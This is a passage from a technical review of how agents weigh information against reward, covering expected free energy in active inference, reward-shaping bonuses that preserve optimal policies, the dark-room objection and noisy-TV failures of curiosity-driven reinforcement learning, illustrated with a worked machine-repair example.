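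Designers therefore use shortcuts, and many common ones remove the reason to explore. Wei describes a method known as QMDP, which works out what each action would be worth if the agent knew the state, then averages those values over the agent's current belief. This implicitly assumes that the uncertainty will be gone by the next step. An agent that expects to learn the machine's fault without testing has no reason to run a test, so it would wait instead. Lidayan and colleagues likewise note that the usual reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, do not inherently account for the value of information.

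An information term can make up for some of what one-step planning leaves out. With β = 1, the one-step agent tests the machine once and then repairs it, as the full planner would, without looking ahead.

### How much the information term recovers

Wei asks how good this replacement is in the case of expected free energy. The standard version plans *open-loop*: it predicts where a sequence of actions will lead but ignores the fact that the agent will update its beliefs along the way. Wei compares three agents. All of them update their beliefs when they observe something, and they differ only in how they plan:

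| Agent | Foresees its own updates | Objective | Value of "test, then repair" at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | Yes | Reward | 0.6 |
| Open-loop | No | Reward | −0.2 |
| Expected free energy | No | Reward + information gain | 0.168 |

The last column applies the comparison to the machine. The open-loop agent expects to still be at 50% when it chooses a repair, so it sees the test as a loss of 0.2. It misses the test's true benefit of 0.8. The information term supplies 0.368 of this, which is less than half but enough to rank testing above an immediate repair, which scores 0.

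Wei also bounds the benefit that open-loop planning misses at each step. It is never negative, and it is at most

R_max / (1 − γ) × √(2 × IG)

where R_max is the size of the largest reward. For the machine, with a single repair still to come, the factor in front of the root is 1. The bound is then 0.86 for the first test, close to the true 0.8, and 0.54 for the second, whose true value is 0. Information gain thus limits how much an observation can be worth, but an informative observation may still be worthless.

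The main theorem concerns regret, here the total discounted reward that each agent loses relative to the Bayes-optimal one:

open-loop regret ≤ ε / (1 − γ) + (C + 1) γ R_max G / (1 − γ)²

expected-free-energy regret ≤ the same amount − (C + 1) G / (1 − γ)

G is the average information gain per step when the Bayes-optimal agent acts. C limits how much more often the other agents reach a given situation than the optimal agent does, and ε reflects how much worse the optimal agent's actions look when judged by the open-loop agent's own values. The information term lowers the bound by an amount that grows with 1 / (1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The loss it is meant to offset grows with the square of that number, so the guaranteed reduction is a smaller share of the loss for agents that look further ahead. If the largest reward is 1, the reduction is 11% of the information-related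 loss at γ = 0.9 and 1% at γ = 0.99.

The theorem does not prove that the agent with the lower line loses less, because both lines are only upper limits on loss. Wei also assumes that the expected-free-energy agent does at least as well as the open-loop one on the first term, and that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. Finding out which of seven equally likely possibilities is true yields only 1.95 nats, and there are only 0.693 nats to learn about the machine in total. Wei chose the 2-nat condition partly for mathematical convenience, and notes that in many environments the uncertainty disappears within a few steps, after which the three agents behave much alike.

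A further assumption is that the agent's preferences make a new observation add, on average, at least as much pragmatic value as it removes in future information gain. Otherwise the agent may become "distracted" by information and neglect its reward. This can happen because information gain is largest when the agent is uncertain, so an agent whose objective includes it can lose value by becoming certain. A planner that seeks only reward, by contrast, generally does better the more certain it is.

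The risk grows when the agent already accounts for its own future learning. Sophisticated inference, a newer form of active inference, plans with updated beliefs but keeps the information term. Wei observes that the rest of its objective already equals the Bayes-optimal one, so the term has no shortfall to correct. In the repair example, β = 1 works perfectly for the one-step agent. But if the full planner also receives 1 for each nat, then after the first reading it values a second test at 0.95 and the repair at 0.8. It keeps testing until one answer leads by two readings, which takes 2.4 tests on average and lowers its expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.49.

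No single weight suits both agents, because the one-step agent runs the first test only if β is above 0.54 and the planner tests too much whenever β is above 0.43. A designer who improves an agent's planning should therefore expect to lower the weight, possibly to zero.

### When active inference maximises reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, reach a compatible result from the other direction. An active inference agent has a preference distribution, a probability distribution that makes wanted outcomes likely. They build it from rewards, with a parameter λ that sets how strongly the agent prefers the better ones:

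preference for an outcome ∝ exp(λ × reward)

In Wei's version of the same construction, information gain has a weight of 1/λ relative to reward. As λ grows without limit, this weight goes to zero and the agent comes to prefer only the outcomes with the highest reward.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit the standard form of active inference chooses reward-maximising actions when a single decision remains, but not in general when there are more. It scores fixed sequences of actions and judges each first action by every sequence that begins with it, including those the agent would abandon once it saw what happened. The same limitation made the reward-seeking mouse in the T-shaped maze ignore the cue. The sophisticated form assumes that later actions will also be the best ones given what the agent has seen by then. In the limit, it plans as dynamic programming does and maximises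 reward over any finite number of steps. If several actions tie, it takes the one that leaves the widest range of future states open.

These proofs assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world and which states carry reward. Under that assumption, they support the classical view, since the agent earns the most reward when its information weight is zero and it decides when to gather information only by planning ahead.

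### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who cannot plan exactly can also choose a form of information bonus that does not alter which behaviour is best. Researchers in reinforcement learning often add an *intrinsic reward*, one that the agent gives itself for novelty or learning, to the reward from the task. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add a bonus safely when it depends on where the agent is. Lidayan and colleagues extend their method to what the agent knows. The designer picks a *potential* φ, a score for the agent's history h so far, and pays the agent for changes in it:

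bonus = γ × φ(h after) − φ(h before)

Information gain has this form when γ = 1 and φ is the negative of the entropy. In the machine example, a test then earns the fall in entropy that it causes. For the bonus to cancel out, the potential must also end at the same value whatever the agent did. Setting it to zero at the end pays the repair for whatever entropy is left. Repairing immediately earns 0.693. Testing first earns 0.368 for the test and 0.325 for the repair, which is again 0.693. Every plan collects the same total on average, so the bonus cannot change which plan is best. (Counting what a repair's outcome reveals, which the example leaves out, would have had the same effect.)

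Lidayan and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that runs indefinitely and discounts the future, where the successive bonuses cancel and leave only the starting potential. They also prove that any bonus without this form makes the agent explore badly in at least some settings. Their theorem applies to meta-learning, in which one learning process produces another. They tested it on a bandit problem with ten tries per round and two options, one giving a reward 10% of the time and the other 90%. Without a bonus, the process slowly learned to produce agents that explored less. A bonus derived from a potential equal to the number of times the agent had chosen the first option that gave a reward sped this up, and the agents still became optimal. Using the same count directly as a reward produced agents that never became optimal, because they stuck with the worse option whenever it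 was the first to give a reward.

For an ordinary learning agent, the potential must also be bounded and never fall. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, so the bonus fades. Lidayan and colleagues gave an agent 100 levers, one of which produced a reward. When the potential counted the different levers tried, the agent explored more at first and then settled on the right lever. When the bonus instead rewarded varied recent choices, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

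However, a bonus can be harmless without helping the agent learn. In Mountain Car, a standard test, a car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When the car was rewarded for its distance from the valley floor, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Turning that distance into a potential removed the harm but did not help the car learn. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far removed the harm and also helped the car learn.

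*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that preserves the best policies for the original task, whereas the meta-learning theorem preserves the best way to learn. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents another method that drops several assumptions of earlier ones. With any such bonus, the weight can change how fast the agent learns, but a poorly chosen weight does not make the wrong behaviour optimal.

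### The case for curiosity in its own right

The classical view assumes that the designer has written down the whole goal and every possibility that matters. In a comment on the forum post *value of information four examples*, a graduate student in operations research calls this the "small world" assumption. The student gives the example of choosing a career, where listing the options is probably harder than picking one, and nobody can predict well what the first round of research will turn up.

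Suppose the machine has a fault C that the agent never considered, and that this fault makes the test read A or B at random. The agent tests once, because it calculated that one test was best, and makes a repair that cannot work. With a higher weight on information, it would have run more tests and might have noticed that the readings conflicted. But the information term is computed from the same model, which contains only A and B, so it doesn't direct the agent toward fault C any more than the payoff does. The agent therefore also needs a way to check whether the data fit its model.

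The argument from an incomplete goal is stronger. What the agent learns about one machine may help with twenty others next week, but a score that ends with the first repair leaves this out. The classical reply is to extend the horizon, which works if the designer can specify the later tasks. If not, β can account for uses that nobody has listed. An agent that is unsure what people want from it has a similar reason to learn more than its current goal requires. Finally, never looking at the bush is optimal for the caterpillar if reward lost during training counts, but a designer who trains an agent in simulation may not care about that loss.

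In some tasks, knowledge is itself the goal. Wei mentions models of active sensing, such as surveying an area, where reducing uncertainty is the main objective and any other reward is an optional addition. Wei also suggests that "Bayes optimal" may mean more than maximising utility and may include gaining the most information, as in the design of experiments. In philosophy, *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) treats the pragmatic and epistemic value of gathering evidence separately. If knowledge is a goal alongside reward, the weight between them can't be calculated from later payoffs, so the designer has to decide how much reward a nat of information is worth.

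## Write both terms in one objective: expected free energy

Expected free energy, the objective used in active inference, measures goals and information in the same unit, the nat, and adds them with no coefficient. The algebra is sound, but how much reward a nat of information is worth still depends on how strongly the designer states the goals.

### From surprise to expected free energy

The formula grew out of a theory of perception. If an agent's model gives an observation o the probability p(o), the *surprisal* of o is −ln p(o), which is 0.105 nats for an observation given a probability of 90% and 2.303 nats for one given 10%. To calculate p(o) exactly, the agent would have to sum over every hidden state that could have produced o, which is often infeasible. It therefore minimises an upper bound on the surprisal, the *variational free energy*, which also brings its approximate beliefs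 closer to those that Bayes' rule would give. The free energy principle, the wider theory behind active inference, holds that all self-organising systems, including living organisms, act and perceive so as to keep their surprisal low.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) explain in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that when the agent plans, it has not yet seen the observation, so it has to average over the ones it predicts instead. It also needs goals, which enter through the preference distribution, pref(o). This distribution describes the outcomes the agent wants, not the ones it forecasts. The agent treats the outcomes it wants as if they were the ones to expect, and looks for actions that would bring them about.

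For an action a, let q(s | a) be the agent's belief about the hidden state s before the observation, and q(s | o, a) its belief afterwards. The expected free energy of the action is

G(a) = E[ln q(s | a) − ln m(o, s)]

where the average runs over the states and observations that the agent predicts. Here m is a copy of the agent's model that is biased towards its goals. Observations have the probabilities that the agent wants them to have, and each one leads to the same belief about the state as it normally would:

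m(o, s) = pref(o) × q(s | o, a)

Putting this into the definition and separating the logarithms gives

G(a) = E[ln q(s | a) − ln q(s | o, a)] − E[ln pref(o)]

The first average compares the belief before the observation with the belief after it, and equals minus the information gain. The result is

G(a) = −IG(a) − E[ln pref(o)]

or minus epistemic value minus pragmatic value. An agent that picks the action with the lowest G therefore maximises the sum of the two.

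The same quantity splits in another way. By Bayes' rule, the ratio q(s | a) / q(s | o, a) equals q(o | a) / p(o | s), where q(o | a) is the predicted probability of the observation and p(o | s) its probability in a given state. Using the second ratio in place of the first gives

G(a) = E[ln q(o | a) − ln pref(o)] + E[−ln p(o | s)]

The first average is the *risk*. It measures how far the predicted distribution of outcomes is from the wanted one, and it is zero when the two match. The second is the *ambiguity*, the randomness that would remain in the observation even if the agent knew the state. For the machine's test, the ambiguity is the 0.325 nats of noise found earlier, whatever the agent believes.

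Both splits assume that the agent updates its belief exactly by Bayes' rule. If the agent only approximates this update, there is a further term for the error. Li and colleagues set that term to zero, arguing that an agent cannot optimise against a truth it cannot access.

### Scoring the repairs

To use the formula on the broken machine, the designer has to turn payoffs into probabilities. The simplest rule makes each outcome's preference proportional to exp(payoff):

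| Outcome | Payoff | Preference | −ln preference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right repair | +1 | 57.5% | 0.553 |
| Wrong repair | −1 | 7.8% | 2.553 |
| Test reads A | −0.2 | 17.3% | 1.753 |
| Test reads B | −0.2 | 17.3% | 1.753 |

The last column is 1.553 minus the payoff. The 1.553 comes from making the probabilities add up to one, and it cancels whenever the agent compares plans with the same number of steps. The expected free energies are then:

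| Belief in A | Action | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Repair for A | −1.553 | 0 | 1.553 |
| 50% | Test | −1.753 | 0.368 | 1.385 |
| 90% | Repair for A | −0.753 | 0 | 0.753 |
| 90% | Test | −1.753 | 0.146 | 1.606 |

The agent tests once and then repairs, as it did with the one-step score at β = 1. Splitting expected free energy the other way, into risk and ambiguity, gives the same value for the first test. The risk is 1.059 and the ambiguity is 0.325, for a total of 1.385 (the last digit differs because the terms are rounded).

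The example sets the information gain from repairs to zero by its own convention. Read literally, the formula would credit an immediate repair with 0.693 nats for revealing the fault. The repair's expected free energy would fall to 0.860, and the agent would repair without testing. Changing the strength of the agent's preferences would not help, because an immediate repair would beat the test on both payoff and information. A designer who uses a one-step version of this objective therefore has to exclude whatever the agent learns from its last action.

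### The weight inside the preferences

Proponents of active inference claim that the objective resolves the conflict between exploring and exploiting. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, treats the two as different ways of minimising uncertainty. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) goes further and says the sum of epistemic and pragmatic value defines the optimal trade-off. In a common account, the agent explores until it has nothing left to learn and then pursues its goals.

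The machine example does not fit that account. At a belief of 90%, the agent repairs the machine even though another test would still yield 0.146 nats of information. Because the test is noisy, there would always be a little more to learn, so something other than the end of learning must determine when the agent stops testing.

Li and colleagues show what it is. They give each outcome a cost h, which is high for unwanted outcomes, and define the preferences as

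pref(o) = exp(−h(o) / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and 1/β does the work of Da Costa and colleagues' λ, so that a small β means strong preferences. Taking logarithms gives

−E[ln pref(o)] = E[h(o)] / β + ln Z

and so, apart from a constant, expected free energy is E[h] / β − IG. Multiplying by β does not change which action comes out lowest, so the agent chooses the action that maximises

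β × IG(a) − E[h(o)]

This is the weighted objective from the beginning of the report, with cost in place of payoff. The designer still sets the weight by choosing how sharply the preferences distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. The table above implicitly used β = 1.

Doubling every log-preference has the same effect as halving β. For the machine, the right repair's preference rises from 57.5% to 83.4%, the wrong repair's falls to 1.5%, and each test reading gets 7.6%. An immediate repair now has an expected free energy of 2.182 and a test has 2.214, so the agent repairs without testing. Its goals are in the same order as before, but the penalty for testing has doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 nats and now exceeds the 0.368 nats of information the test still provides. The stronger preference for the right repair has therefore made the agent less careful about finding it. With payoffs converted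 in this way, the agent tests only if its designer assigns the right repair less than about 40 times the preference probability of the wrong one.

Published simulations set these strengths by hand. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) uses log preferences of +2 for reward and −2 for punishment in a T-shaped maze, which makes the reward about 55 times as probable as the punishment in the preference distribution. Sajid and colleagues used +6 and −6 in a similar maze, a ratio of about 160,000. Relative to these payoffs, a nat of information counts three times as much in the first simulation as in the second.

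The two extreme agents are limits of the same formula. If the preferences are uniform, the pragmatic term is the same for every action. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) includes a short proof that information gain alone then ranks the actions, as long as any costs are counted separately. Da Costa and colleagues recover reward maximisation in the opposite limit, where the preferences become infinitely sharp and information gain drops out.

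A shared unit still makes the two terms easy to add and gives the weight a concrete meaning, as the odds that the designer puts on good outcomes over bad ones. But the unit does not determine those odds. Ortega and Braun (2015), in *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, point out that information terms can even be read as the cost of processing information instead of as a bonus for exploring. The formula also does not guarantee good decisions. Wei's result that the information term narrows the gap to the Bayes-optimal agent requires restrictive conditions, and *Curiosity is Knowledge* proves its guarantees for agents with a sufficiently large β, which assumes that someone has already set β.

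### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that an agent trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected happens in it. Yet animals leave such rooms to look for food and explore. The underlying problem, according to *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, is that exploring means observing something uncertain, which tends to produce an unpredictable outcome.

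One reply is that an agent plans with expected free energy, which favours actions that lead to observations that would change its beliefs. The agent keeps the surprisal of its current observations low by explaining them well, but it seeks out future observations that it cannot yet predict, and a dark room offers none of these.

The weight determines whether this gets the agent out of the room. Suppose the agent with the broken machine can also wait in the dark, at a payoff of zero, and learn nothing. With β = 1, testing scores 0.168 and waiting scores 0, so the agent tests. With β = 0.5, testing scores −0.016, while waiting and a blind repair both score 0. The agent may then wait indefinitely, even though it could expect 0.6 from testing once and then repairing. The agent will also eventually have nothing left to learn, and will then need another reason to leave.

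The other reply supplies that reason. Surprisal in this theory is relative to what the agent prefers, so an animal whose preference distribution gives a high probability to being fed would find a long stay in an empty room very surprising. If waiting in the dark had a payoff of −0.5, the agent with the machine would leave the room at any β. This answers the objection, but the principle then explains much less. The agent leaves the room because of its preferences, and an agent with the opposite preferences could follow the same instruction to avoid surprise.

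The dark room also shows that minimising ambiguity alone does not make an agent seek information. Its ambiguity is zero, less than the test's 0.325, because the agent sees the same darkness whatever the machine's fault is. The observation is perfectly reliable but reveals nothing about the fault. An action gets credit for information only when the risk is added to its ambiguity, because the risk falls as the predicted observations become more varied.

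### Whether the theory implies the information term

Proponents of active inference claim that the information term follows from the free energy principle, not just that it is useful. They usually argue that an agent that must minimise free energy has to believe that its future behaviour will minimise it too. Since the agent does not know the future, it should minimise the free energy it expects.

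Millidge and colleagues accept the form of this argument but deny that it leads to G. They set two requirements for a natural extension of free energy to the future. It should measure how far the agent's updated belief is from its model, as variational free energy does, and it should be an upper bound on the surprisal the agent expects. The quantity that meets both is what they call the *free energy of the future*:

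FEF(a) = E[ln q(s | o, a) − ln m(o, s)]

FEF(a) differs from G(a) only in its first term, which uses the belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. The two first terms differ by the information gain, so G(a) = FEF(a) − IG(a). On this account, expected free energy contains the information term because of the choice of definition.

The free energy of the future is 1.753 for the machine's first test and 1.553 for an immediate repair, so an agent that minimised it would repair without testing. The test also shows that G is not an upper bound on expected surprisal, as Millidge and colleagues describe. Its expected surprisal under the agent's preferences is 1.753, but its G is 1.385. An action can therefore have a low G because it is informative, even if it doesn't make the agent's observations any less surprising.

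They also argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration, so that the agent pursues its goals while learning as little as possible. Whether it does depends on how the biased model is written. With m as defined above, the two beliefs cancel and leave only −E[ln pref(o)], which neither rewards nor penalises information. The penalty appears when they split the model differently and set information gain against a second term, for how well the states predict the wanted observations. Their main point holds either way, because neither version gives the agent a reason to explore.

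Millidge and colleagues' own proposal, the *free energy of the expected future*, measures the gap between what the agent predicts and what it wants, taken over states and observations together. It keeps the information term and has a clearer rationale. It also reduces to the ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so one objective can serve for both perceiving and planning. But it equals G minus the ambiguity, so it rewards the agent for noise as well as information. In effect, this is the entropy-seeking agent with goals added. They present this as an additional drive to explore, but it could be a serious drawback in a world with many sources of noise.

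They stress that none of this is a reason to avoid using expected free energy as an objective. But it means that a designer who adopts this objective is choosing to reward information, just like one who adds an information bonus to a reward.

### Planning as inference

More recent work approaches the question from the other side and asks what would have to be added to ordinary free energy for G to come out. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) proves a theorem to this effect. The agent starts with its model of the world, multiplies it by a preference distribution, and multiplies the result by *epistemic priors*, factors that make informative courses of action more probable. Minimising the variational free energy of this enlarged model is then the same as minimising

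E[G(u)] + complexity

where u is a plan and the complexity measures how far the agent's beliefs about its plans and their results depart from its original model.

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the construction to agents that must also learn their model's parameters. One of its epistemic priors favours states in which the observations are easy to predict, and another favours observations that would change the agent's beliefs about the parameters. The method needs a correction because variational free energy by itself rewards an agent for keeping its choice of action random.

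In practice, this lets the same procedure handle perceiving, learning and planning. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, report that the epistemic priors made agents seek information in their experiments. When actions had random effects, inferring a policy that can respond to what happens also worked better than inferring a fixed plan. Breaking the problem up over time let the method run in environments too large for existing active inference methods that store their model as tables.

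The theorem does less to settle the dispute about foundations. Its priors are calculated from the agent's current beliefs about what it would learn, whereas an ordinary prior expresses what the agent believed before it saw any data. They are also chosen so that G appears. The information term therefore enters through the priors, much as Millidge and colleagues found that it enters through the definition.

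### Versions that are not interchangeable

Researchers use several formulas for expected free energy and often treat them as the same. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) compares four of them. The first two are the splits derived above, which are equal. The third measures risk over hidden states instead of observations, so the designer specifies which states of the world the agent should want. The fourth rewards the agent for keeping a wide range of states open and penalizes it for states that are unwanted or give noisy observations. The third and fourth are equal, but in general they are only upper bounds on the first two.

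This matters for the claim that the theory implies the objective. Champion and colleagues find a published justification for the version with risk over states, which assumes that the agent will end up in the states it prefers. They find none for the version with information gain and pragmatic value, which so far rests on its intuitive appeal. Later work by Friston and colleagues derives all four versions as equal, but only for systems with almost no random fluctuations. In these systems each observation identifies the state, so there is no ambiguity to measure.

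Preferences over observations also cannot always be translated into preferences over states. In Champion and colleagues' example, a sensor reports which of two states the world is in and is right 60% of the time. The designer wants the first reading 80% of the time. Even if the world were always in the first state, that reading would appear only 60% of the time, so no preference over states could produce 80%. Solving the equations gives the two states "probabilities" of 2 and −1. Either kind of preference works well by itself, and Champion and colleagues do not doubt that existing active inference agents are coherent. But a designer who uses both kinds has to check that they are compatible.

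An error in the information term can be harder to notice. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines a formula for epistemic value that influenced many agents built with neural networks. In one of its two numerical experiments, the formula's value rose as two distributions became more alike, so maximising it would not have promoted exploration. The value could also become strongly negative. Expected information gain is never negative, so negative values are good reason to suspect an error in the formula or its approximation.

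### When the information term has no effect

Even a correct information term does nothing in the linear-Gaussian systems introduced earlier, where every action is equally informative. For a single quantity measured by a single sensor, the information gain is

IG = ½ ln(1 + Σ / R)

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. The predicted value itself does not appear. A control signal that is simply added to the state changes that value and leaves both variances alone.

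Corva credits the general result to Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries, who proved it for every policy and horizon. In these systems, an agent that minimises expected free energy only steers its predicted outcomes towards its preferences. They concluded that such agents show no epistemic drive "under any circumstances". However, they found that an agent that drops its goals and maximises only the information term can still explore if its actions change how the system evolves, rather than just pushing the state in one direction or another.

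Control engineers had found much the same thing about fifty years earlier. Bar-Shalom and Tse asked when a controller can treat its estimate of the state as if it were the truth, and linked this to whether its actions can change the accuracy of later estimates. Probing is useless if they cannot. Corva shows that, with a single sensor reading at each step, sensor noise that varies with the state is enough to make the information term matter again, as in the earlier example where noise grew with distance, even though everything else about the system is still linear and Gaussian. The term remains constant if the noise varies only in places the agent cannot reach. The proof covers agents that use a standard approximation, evaluating the noise at the predicted state, and Corva leaves open whether an exact Bayesian agent would behave the same way.

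With several sensor readings, actions can inform the agent about different quantities and still have the same total information gain. In an example of Corva's, the agent measures two quantities, each with a prior variance of 1, and its position determines how noisy each measurement is. The noise variances are 1 and 2 at one end of the range, and 2 and 1 at the other. The total gain is 0.549 nats at both ends, so no value of β would make the agent prefer one to the other. But the agent gains 0.347 nats about the first quantity at the first end and only 0.203 at the second. If the task depends only on the first quantity, the designer can make the agent go to the first end by counting only the information about that quantity.

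## Choose which uncertainty counts

The weight β multiplies an amount of information, measured in nats, regardless of what the information is about. If most of the available information is irrelevant to the task, no weight makes the agent behave well.

Suppose that the broken machine stands in a warehouse with an endless supply of parts, each bearing a three-digit serial number. Reading a number costs 0.2, the same as a test. All thousand numbers are equally likely, so each reading removes ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats of uncertainty, none of it about the fault. These are the one-step scores at the 50% belief:

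| β | Repair | Test | Read a serial number | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.193 | −0.062 | Repairs without testing |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.163 | 0.491 | Reads serial numbers forever |
| 1 | 0 | 0.168 | 6.708 | Reads serial numbers forever |

Reading a serial number yields almost 19 times as many nats as running a test for the same price, so the agent prefers reading to testing at any positive weight β. When β is above 0.029, it also prefers reading to a blind repair. Reading leaves its belief about the fault at 50%, so it faces the same choice at every later step.

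Suppose someone else runs the test and tells the agent the result. A repair now scores 0.8, but another serial number scores more if β exceeds 0.145. Even in an empty warehouse, the agent runs the test itself only if β exceeds 0.54. It would therefore need β above 0.54 to run the test and below 0.145 to act on the result.

The remedy is for the information term to measure only the reduction in uncertainty about the fault. A serial number then provides 0 nats and scores −0.2 at every weight. With β = 1, the agent again tests once and repairs.

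### Uncertainty that nothing can remove

Suppose that the machine also has a broken display, which shows a new random digit each time the agent looks. Watching the display for longer doesn't make the next digit any easier to predict, so this uncertainty is *irreducible* (many papers say "aleatoric"). Uncertainty about the fault or a serial number is *reducible* ("epistemic"), because the agent can learn what they are.

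| Observation | Expected surprise (nats) | Information gain, all subjects | Information gain about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken display | 2.303 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial number | 6.908 | 6.908 | 0 |
| First test | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

Surprise is much easier to measure than information gain. The agent predicts what it will see, looks, and uses its prediction error as the reward, so it doesn't need probabilities over everything it doesn't know. But noise increases this reward, as it does the entropy-seeking agent's utility. If looking at the display carries a penalty of 0.2 and β is 1, each look scores 2.103 on expected surprise, while a repair that is certain to work scores 1.

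Researchers call this failure the *noisy television*. It appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward for curiosity in 1991, according to Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, 2021). The best-known demonstration came in 2018, when Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games, with prediction error as their only reward (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*). With one way of encoding the screen, the curious agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest this is because game designers tend to reward players for reaching new things.

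They had not seen agents drawn to noise in the games, so they built a test for it. An agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms for a reward of +1 at the far end. It never found the goal with that reward alone, but with curiosity added it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when run for long enough.

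Burda and colleagues add that a weak model or a partial view of the world can have the same effect as true randomness, because the agent's errors then persist even where nothing is random.

Filtering the agent's observations doesn't reliably solve the problem. One of the encodings in the maze was trained to identify the action the agent had just taken, so it tended to drop whatever the agent could not influence. It still kept the television, because the agent could control it with a remote.

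### Rewarding only what the agent can still learn

Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Watching noise does not improve the agent's predictions, so on average it brings no reward. Some later methods reward disagreement among several models, which shrinks as the models learn the same average. Others count how often the agent has visited each place. Another method, random network distillation (RND), has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network, so the world's dynamics add no randomness to the target.

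Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, instead estimate how much error will remain when learning is over, and subtract it:

reward = current prediction error − estimated final prediction error

A second network, the critic, learns the estimate alongside the agent's model. Setting the estimate to zero gives the original prediction-error reward, and replacing it with the error after one more update gives Schmidhuber's remedy.

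They compared these rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. Every cell in one half showed a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and every cell in the other half showed a new random pattern at each visit. The table gives the agent's average prediction error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, over five runs:

| What the agent was rewarded for | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
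| RND error, given the picture | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND error, given the location | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

Four of the curiosity rewards did worse than random movement, which is a strong baseline on a grid with no obstacles. The fall in error is correct on average but noisy, because the agent calculates it from a single observation. The critic pools many observations, and its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the truth after 400 steps. The two RND rows use the same method with different inputs, yet one result is near the bottom of the range and the other near the top. The test covered one small world where noise is cleanly separated from what can be learned, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tried the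 method in more complex environments.

Removing noise from the reward would not get the first agent out of the warehouse, because it can learn every serial number. Lidayan and colleagues describe an equivalent problem with televisions, in which a form of curiosity that ignores a screen flipping between a few preset images could still keep an agent forever in front of a screen that steps through an endless series of new ones.

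### A penalty for randomness

Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, go further and charge the agent for randomness. Let θ stand for the unknown rules by which the world responds to actions, and S′ for the state that follows an action. The action's score is

U = I(θ; S′) − λ × E[H(S′ | θ)]

The first term is the information gain about the rules. The second is the randomness that would remain if the agent knew them, multiplied by a penalty λ. Information gain equals total expected surprise minus this remaining randomness, so the score can also be written as

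U = H(S′) − (1 + λ) × E[H(S′ | θ)]

With λ = −1 this is expected surprise, which leads agents to the noisy television. With λ = 0 it is plain information gain, and with a positive λ the agent avoids noise even when it has nothing left to learn. They added this penalty to expected free energy themselves. The usual ambiguity term concerns noisy observations of a hidden state, but their agent sees the state directly.

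Putting the fault in place of θ and the observation in place of S′ applies the penalty to the agent at the machine. With λ = 0.5, the setting they use, the information value of the broken display falls from 0 to −1.151 nats, and that of the first test falls from 0.368 to 0.206. If the information term also covers serial numbers, each one keeps its full 6.9 nats. The penalty therefore lowers the value of a useful test because the instrument is imperfect, but does not lower the value of the irrelevant serial numbers. At β = 1, the test's one-step score drops from 0.168 to 0.006, and with λ above 0.52 the agent would repair blindly, so the designer now has to set λ as well as β.

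The working version replaces both terms with estimates:

reward = N − λ ln(1 + max(0, V − αF) / σ²)

Here N is a novelty bonus, V is the estimated variance of what follows the action, and F is the novelty the agent expects over the next few steps. Subtracting αF reduces or removes the penalty when a noisy action leads somewhere informative, and σ² sets how much noise can be ignored. The design could also measure novelty by the disagreement among five networks, but their outputs became almost identical, so in practice N is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times the agent has taken the same action in the same situation.

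Furutanpey and Dustdar tested this on two 10 × 10 grids with the same settings and no task reward. One contained butterflies that moved at random, and the other was a still maze with one exit. Averages over 15 runs were as follows:

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best success rate in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Random walker | 2.29 | 0% |
| Surprise minimiser | 2.71 | 1% |
| Model disagreement | 1.72 | 100% |
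| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| Novelty minus randomness penalty | 3.47 | 79% |
| Trained on the task reward | 4.11 | 93% |

The surprise minimiser failed in the maze for the reason given in the dark-room objection, and the agent driven by disagreement caught fewer butterflies than a random walker. The new reward did reasonably well in both worlds, but so did the older RND, which caught slightly fewer butterflies and, at its best, always found the exit. The new agent's success in the maze also fell to 4% by the end of training, once it had little left to discover. The other agents without a task reward declined late in training too, as expected, since they were not rewarded for reaching the exit.

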